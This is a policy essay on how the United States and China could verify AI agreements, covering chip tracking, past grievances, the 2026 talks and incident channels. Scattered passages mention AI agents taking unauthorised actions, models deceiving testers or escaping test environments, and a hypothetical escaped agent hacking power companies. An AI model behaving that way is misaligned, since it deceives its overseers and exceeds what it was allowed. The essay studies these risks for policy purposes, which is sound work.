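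Records of chip supply may be more reliable, because factories and customers leave traces in more than one country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference suggests large-scale smuggling, although it does not show where the chips are now. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips before searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making AI chips, and in 2024 more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity went to computing other than AI.

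If governments tracked new production well, a hidden stock of chips could not grow. Its owner would struggle to replace failed chips, and the stock would fall further behind as newer chips improved. But better training methods would make each old chip more useful.

### Missing tools and copyable knowledge

Barnett rates how hard each of the 15 developments would be to reverse:

| Rating | Developments |
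|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways to defeat hardware monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspection; weak deterrence |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production; training across separate sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less compute or gain ability by running longer; creation of a dangerous model; its release; release of an AI that can survive by itself |

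Everything in the last row is knowledge or software. Nobody can withdraw a training method that thousands of people have learned, or prove that a file has no other copies. Further research could make monitoring equipment harder to defeat and might make small sites easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether the present limits on detection are fundamental. Deletion is different because better tools could show what happened to weights inside a sealed system but could not search every disk outside it. The most promising research on deletion would therefore look for ways to keep copies from leaving the system, and governments would need to install these safeguards before training began.

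The middle row depends heavily on timing. Barnett recommends that governments locate existing chips now and require new ones to report their location. He also wants small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. This would make the chips easier to track but give a few cloud companies more control over who can use AI.

He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should prepare early. Critics could fairly object that this argument supports acting early whatever the evidence. The argument is more convincing for a chip register than for a halt to training, since a register costs much less and would be useful under many policies. Delay also makes the register harder to complete. The computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If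 that continued for two years, the computing power sold each quarter would be about six times as large, and inspectors would have to trace all the chips sold in the meantime.

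## The United States and China: remembered grievances and the AI talks of 2026

The United States and China would both have to consent to a chip register or data centre inspections, and each remembers a wrong done by the other. American officials recall what Xi Jinping said in Washington in 2015. Chinese officials recall a ship that foreigners searched in 1993 for chemicals it wasn't carrying. These memories affect what each side will accept as evidence, and they are part of the background to the AI talks that the two governments revived in 2026.

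### Two statements from 2015

Xi and President Obama announced on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit, that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The year before, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, and in the weeks before the visit American officials had told reporters they were preparing sanctions.

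The hacking did decline. The security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed worked from China, and found that the monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, well before the pledge, when Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption. The crackdown may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit.

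American officials later concluded that the thefts had resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said their hacking broke the pledge. China denied the accusation.

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Kimmel has a point, because companies could often detect a break-in, but to prove a violation they also had to show that a government knew of it and meant to help a business. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness because it defines its ban by purpose. Still, a couple of quieter years had some value, and the threat of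 sanctions probably helped produce them.

At a press conference on the day of the pledge, Xi also said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was building on disputed reefs. By December 2016, satellite pictures published by CSIS showed anti-aircraft guns on the new islands, and in 2018 American officials said China had put missiles on three of them. China answered that it was entitled to defend its own territory and that American naval patrols were the real militarisation. The Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise, but the missiles stayed. The weapons had been easy to detect, but Xi had stated an intention rather than promised to keep particular weapons off particular reefs, and the United States had no effective response.

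An American negotiator who remembers the 2015 pledge will want inspectors to check things that can be counted, such as chips. But the negotiator will hesitate to let Chinese inspectors into American AI companies, where they might steal the kind of secrets the pledge was supposed to protect.

### The search of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for mustard gas and nerve gas to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it, and the US government persuaded countries around the Gulf to refuse it entry, so it waited at sea for about three weeks. China denied the charge but eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials inspected the cargo with advice from American experts and found neither of the alleged chemicals.

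The United States said it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, and refused to apologise. Chinese accounts often add that the Americans cut off the ship's satellite navigation. Nobody has confirmed this, and the story may have been exaggerated as people retold it.

The search worked well. It answered a factual question, and officials from a third country took part. But China gained very little by proving its innocence, since the United States faced no consequences for its mistake. When an American proposes challenge inspections of data centres, a Chinese official who remembers the *Yinhe* will expect secret accusations, foreigners searching Chinese computers, and no apology when they find nothing.

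Better rules might remove this objection, though more accurate sensors would not. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council can consider making a state that abuses a challenge inspection pay for the inspection. An AI agreement could also provide for a public statement clearing the accused state and compensation for the hours its chips were idle.

### Back doors and trackers

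The United States barred the sale of its best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. In April 2025 Washington stopped those sales too, and in July it said it would allow them again.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had back doors that could be used to locate it or switch it off remotely. The regulator cited calls in the American Congress for advanced chips to report their location. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches. The regulator published no evidence, and it had another possible motive, because the Chinese government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

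The suspicion had some basis, however. Two weeks later Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers into some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. An NSA document published in 2014 had described how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed its own devices. In both cases the American government had secretly added devices to American hardware, though neither case involved a flaw in the chips.

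A treaty would need chip functions very similar to the ones China complained about. A chip that proves its location to inspectors also reveals it to the United States, and a remote off-switch that enforces a treaty could also enforce a blockade. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where American chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the US government or its auditors could introduce these checks in about a year. The checks are meant to enforce export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald add that the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

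Using one system for both would save time, but China would have to rely on equipment the United States built to enforce an embargo against it. The United States would have a similar problem with logs produced by Chinese chips. Both countries would probably find it easier to accept a separate device that engineers from each side had designed and taken apart, like the network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose, than any feature inside one country's chip.

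### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. The first meeting was held in Geneva in May 2024, as Lawfare recounts. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about export controls, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise, since neither leader had an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. The statement included no way to verify that either side was keeping the promise.

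Official AI talks resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Beijing that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement for some time, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls telling.

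A written American commitment followed Xi's state visit to Washington in September. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

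Much was still open. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that advanced chips had not been part of the talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Greer also said that most governments have no AI department, so it is not obvious whom to call.

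On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

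### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view of what both countries should do, and did not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

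Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The commitments of the past two years therefore differ a good deal in how firmly anyone has recorded them:

| Date | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
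| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Chinese announcement, with no matching American statement at first |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | White House fact sheet |
| November 2026 | Coordination to keep AI under human control | Chinese written account, as Xi's words |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |
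| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |

Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the military understanding uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Even an officer who has five seconds to accept a machine's recommendation could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on it unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

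Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding may be sincere, but it closely resembles Xi's statement about the Spratly Islands, which also concerned leaders' intentions and which each side later interpreted differently. An American who accused China in 2030 of breaking the understanding would have to quote an American official to prove that it existed.

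Even when the two countries agree on wording, they may mean different things by it. In a speech in July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such phrases can refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. After the H20 dispute, a Chinese official could reasonably say that AI running on American chips is not under Chinese control.

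### The rule on rented computing power

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. As ChinaTalk explains, anyone who supplies chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Companies with Chinese parents count as Chinese. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences. Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments every month.

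ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power. They make up about a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. For every 10% of this rented computing that the rule stops, China's supply for advanced training would be set back by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back by a little over five months. Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed less, because Chinese companies also learn from American models.

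Enforcement is uncertain, partly because the Commerce Department faces the same problem as a treaty inspectorate. The rule exempts chips that a company uses only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Officials will have to determine whether a cluster in Malaysia is ranking videos or training a language model, and the company renting it has a strong incentive to claim the exempt use.

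China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

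The rule does not prove hostile intentions, because a government that only feared China's AI would want it just as much, a problem known as the security dilemma. But it gives Chinese officials good reason to suspect that the United States talks pleasantly about shared risks while trying to keep China behind. The rule influences them more than a fact sheet does because it reduces the computing power available to them now. It could also make a later agreement harder to verify. American officials can trace chips that American companies sell to a data centre in Malaysia. If Chinese companies replace them with chips from Chinese factories, only China will know how many there are until it lets inspectors in.

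### What an incident channel can and cannot build

An incident channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's control and started breaking into American power companies, a quick warning would help even if the two governments distrusted each other, because the Americans could check some of it against what they were seeing on their own networks.

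A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for crises, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. Kimmel expects that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

The second purpose, building a record of honesty, is much harder to achieve. If China reports three incidents in a year, the United States cannot tell whether there were three or thirty. A government that reports more incidents might have more accidents, better detection or more candour, so the count alone is weak evidence of honesty.

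The receiver learns more when it already knows about some incidents from its own sources and can see whether the other side reports them. As an illustration, suppose a candid government reports 90 percent of its serious incidents, and a secretive one that has no idea what its rival knows reports 30 percent. A more skilful secretive government guesses what its rival has discovered and reports 80 percent of those incidents, keeping quiet about the rest. The rival starts out 30 percent confident that the other side is candid, and independently discovers three incidents:

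| What the other side reported | Confidence in its candour if a secretive government could not guess what its rival knew | Confidence if it could guess well |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 92% | 38% |
| Two of the three | 36% | 21% |

Honest reporting therefore builds trust quickly if the reporting side does not know what its rival can see, but hardly at all if it does. For the same reason, inspectors choose which hours of a training run to check only after the company has handed over its records. The United States and China would be wise to keep quiet about how they learn of each other's accidents, even though this secrecy makes complaints harder to prove, as the Americans found with the 9M729 missile.

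A government could voluntarily disclose an embarrassing incident that its rival could not have discovered. That signal would hurt the government more, but a secretive government could imitate it with little harm to itself by confessing to something minor.

Each side already has some independent evidence about the other's models. In August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Chinese officials can read such reports about American models. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so Americans can test those models. What happens inside the companies before release remains hidden in both countries, and a serious loss of control might well begin there.

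The governments may not know about all of those incidents either. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the Indian Express that official Chinese guidance now names the risks of models deceiving their testers, escaping from test environments and improving themselves. But Chinese rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing place inside laboratories, and Amodei's proposal to give them one is not American law. A government can pass on only what its companies tell it. Both governments also have honest reasons to leave things out, because detailed reports could reveal a model's abilities or a security hole that others could use.

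### A joint paper on verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, researchers from the United States, China and other countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The group includes Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. The paper draws on past cooperation to work out what the two countries could verify about each other's AI, and the limits of that verification.

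One step they examine is how to turn a general aim into a concrete claim that someone can check. The commitments of 2026 are mostly aims. Here is what the step might look like for three of them, as an illustration:

| Aim | A claim that someone could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays under human control | A company ran an agreed set of tests on a model before releasing it | What the company did with the model before the tests |
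| Humans take part in military decisions | The software of a particular drone will not fire without a signed order | A later change to the software, or an officer who signs everything |
| Each side reports serious incidents | An incident log matches a hash that the other side received on the day | Incidents that nobody entered in the log |

Each claim is much narrower than the aim it came from so that it can be checked. Governments would have to resist treating a verified claim as proof of the whole aim. The last row shows how a hash could stop a government from rewriting its log after an incident became public.

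Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Among the tools described earlier, audits and interviews fit best under oversight, reruns of training under proof, and chip registers and network recorders under infrastructure. Combining the approaches makes sense for these two countries because each addresses a different grievance. Chinese officials who remember the *Yinhe* may prefer a mathematical proof to a visit by foreign experts, while an American who remembers the 2015 pledge may want someone to inspect the building in person. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and the researchers say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research and testing involving officials and companies.

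They also consider how the two countries could do this research in a way that both trust. That question comes before the choice of a tool, because a device designed only by Americans would meet the same suspicion as the H20. Two of the researchers, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, had worked on an earlier paper about the risk that cooperation would give a rival useful abilities or secrets. That paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), found verification methods to be among the more suitable subjects for cooperation.

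Rival states have done joint research on verification before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later their governments agreed on new verification rules for a treaty that had been signed in 1974 but had not yet taken effect.

In the 1990s, the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran a joint programme on securing nuclear material and on methods for verifying arms control. They held a demonstration together near Beijing in July 1998. The technical work went reasonably well, but the programme ended in a dispute over spying elsewhere, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

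### Sceptics and optimists in both countries

Some American sceptics worry that technical cooperation would help Chinese companies build better AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore describes non-technical subjects, such as how to define red lines or run a safety institute, as less risky. Kimmel reports that other sceptics think China would use drawn-out talks to delay any real limits, and adds that both governments may want to be seen talking while doing nothing.

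Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated 12 possible subjects by importance and by how likely the governments were to make progress. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The people from the unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample was very small, with all 13 people found through one diplomat's contacts, and the former negotiators all came from the American side. The gap between the groups is still notable because the former officials have watched agreements with China fail.

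A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety without waiting for a binding agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes starting with a regular exchange of information and leaving red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. More ambitiously, IFP wants the American government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures.

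IFP's order seems better than Brookings's, at least for research, because Ansari's estimates suggested that the most useful tools are years away. If governments wait until they trust each other to start developing these tools, they will still have to wait years to use them.

Chinese sceptics doubt American motives. Zhao thinks that if a safety proposal also protects the American lead, Beijing will judge it by its effect on competition as well as on safety. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the "negative factors" it had introduced. Kimmel suspects that China may also be applying a lesson from nuclear weapons, where it appears to be building towards parity before discussing limits. If so, China will resist declaring its chips while it has far fewer than the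 United States.

Others in China want more than talks. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for proof of safety instead of promises, which is close to the American demand. CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Dong works, points out that both governments now treat AI safety as a serious policy matter: Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech to it, and the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Zhao expects the easiest subjects to be incident reports, agents that escape control, and misuse by criminals and other non-state groups, none of which would require either country to slow down.

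### The meeting due in December

Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* reports that they are likely to talk one-on-one there.

The two governments are quarrelling again. Sky News Arabia reports that American agencies warned companies about new Chinese regulations, under which firms that obey American sanctions or export controls could lose their assets in China. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. American officials also say that China has not kept a promise to ease supplies of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the leaders will have to divide their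 time between tariffs and the guardrails that Trump announced.
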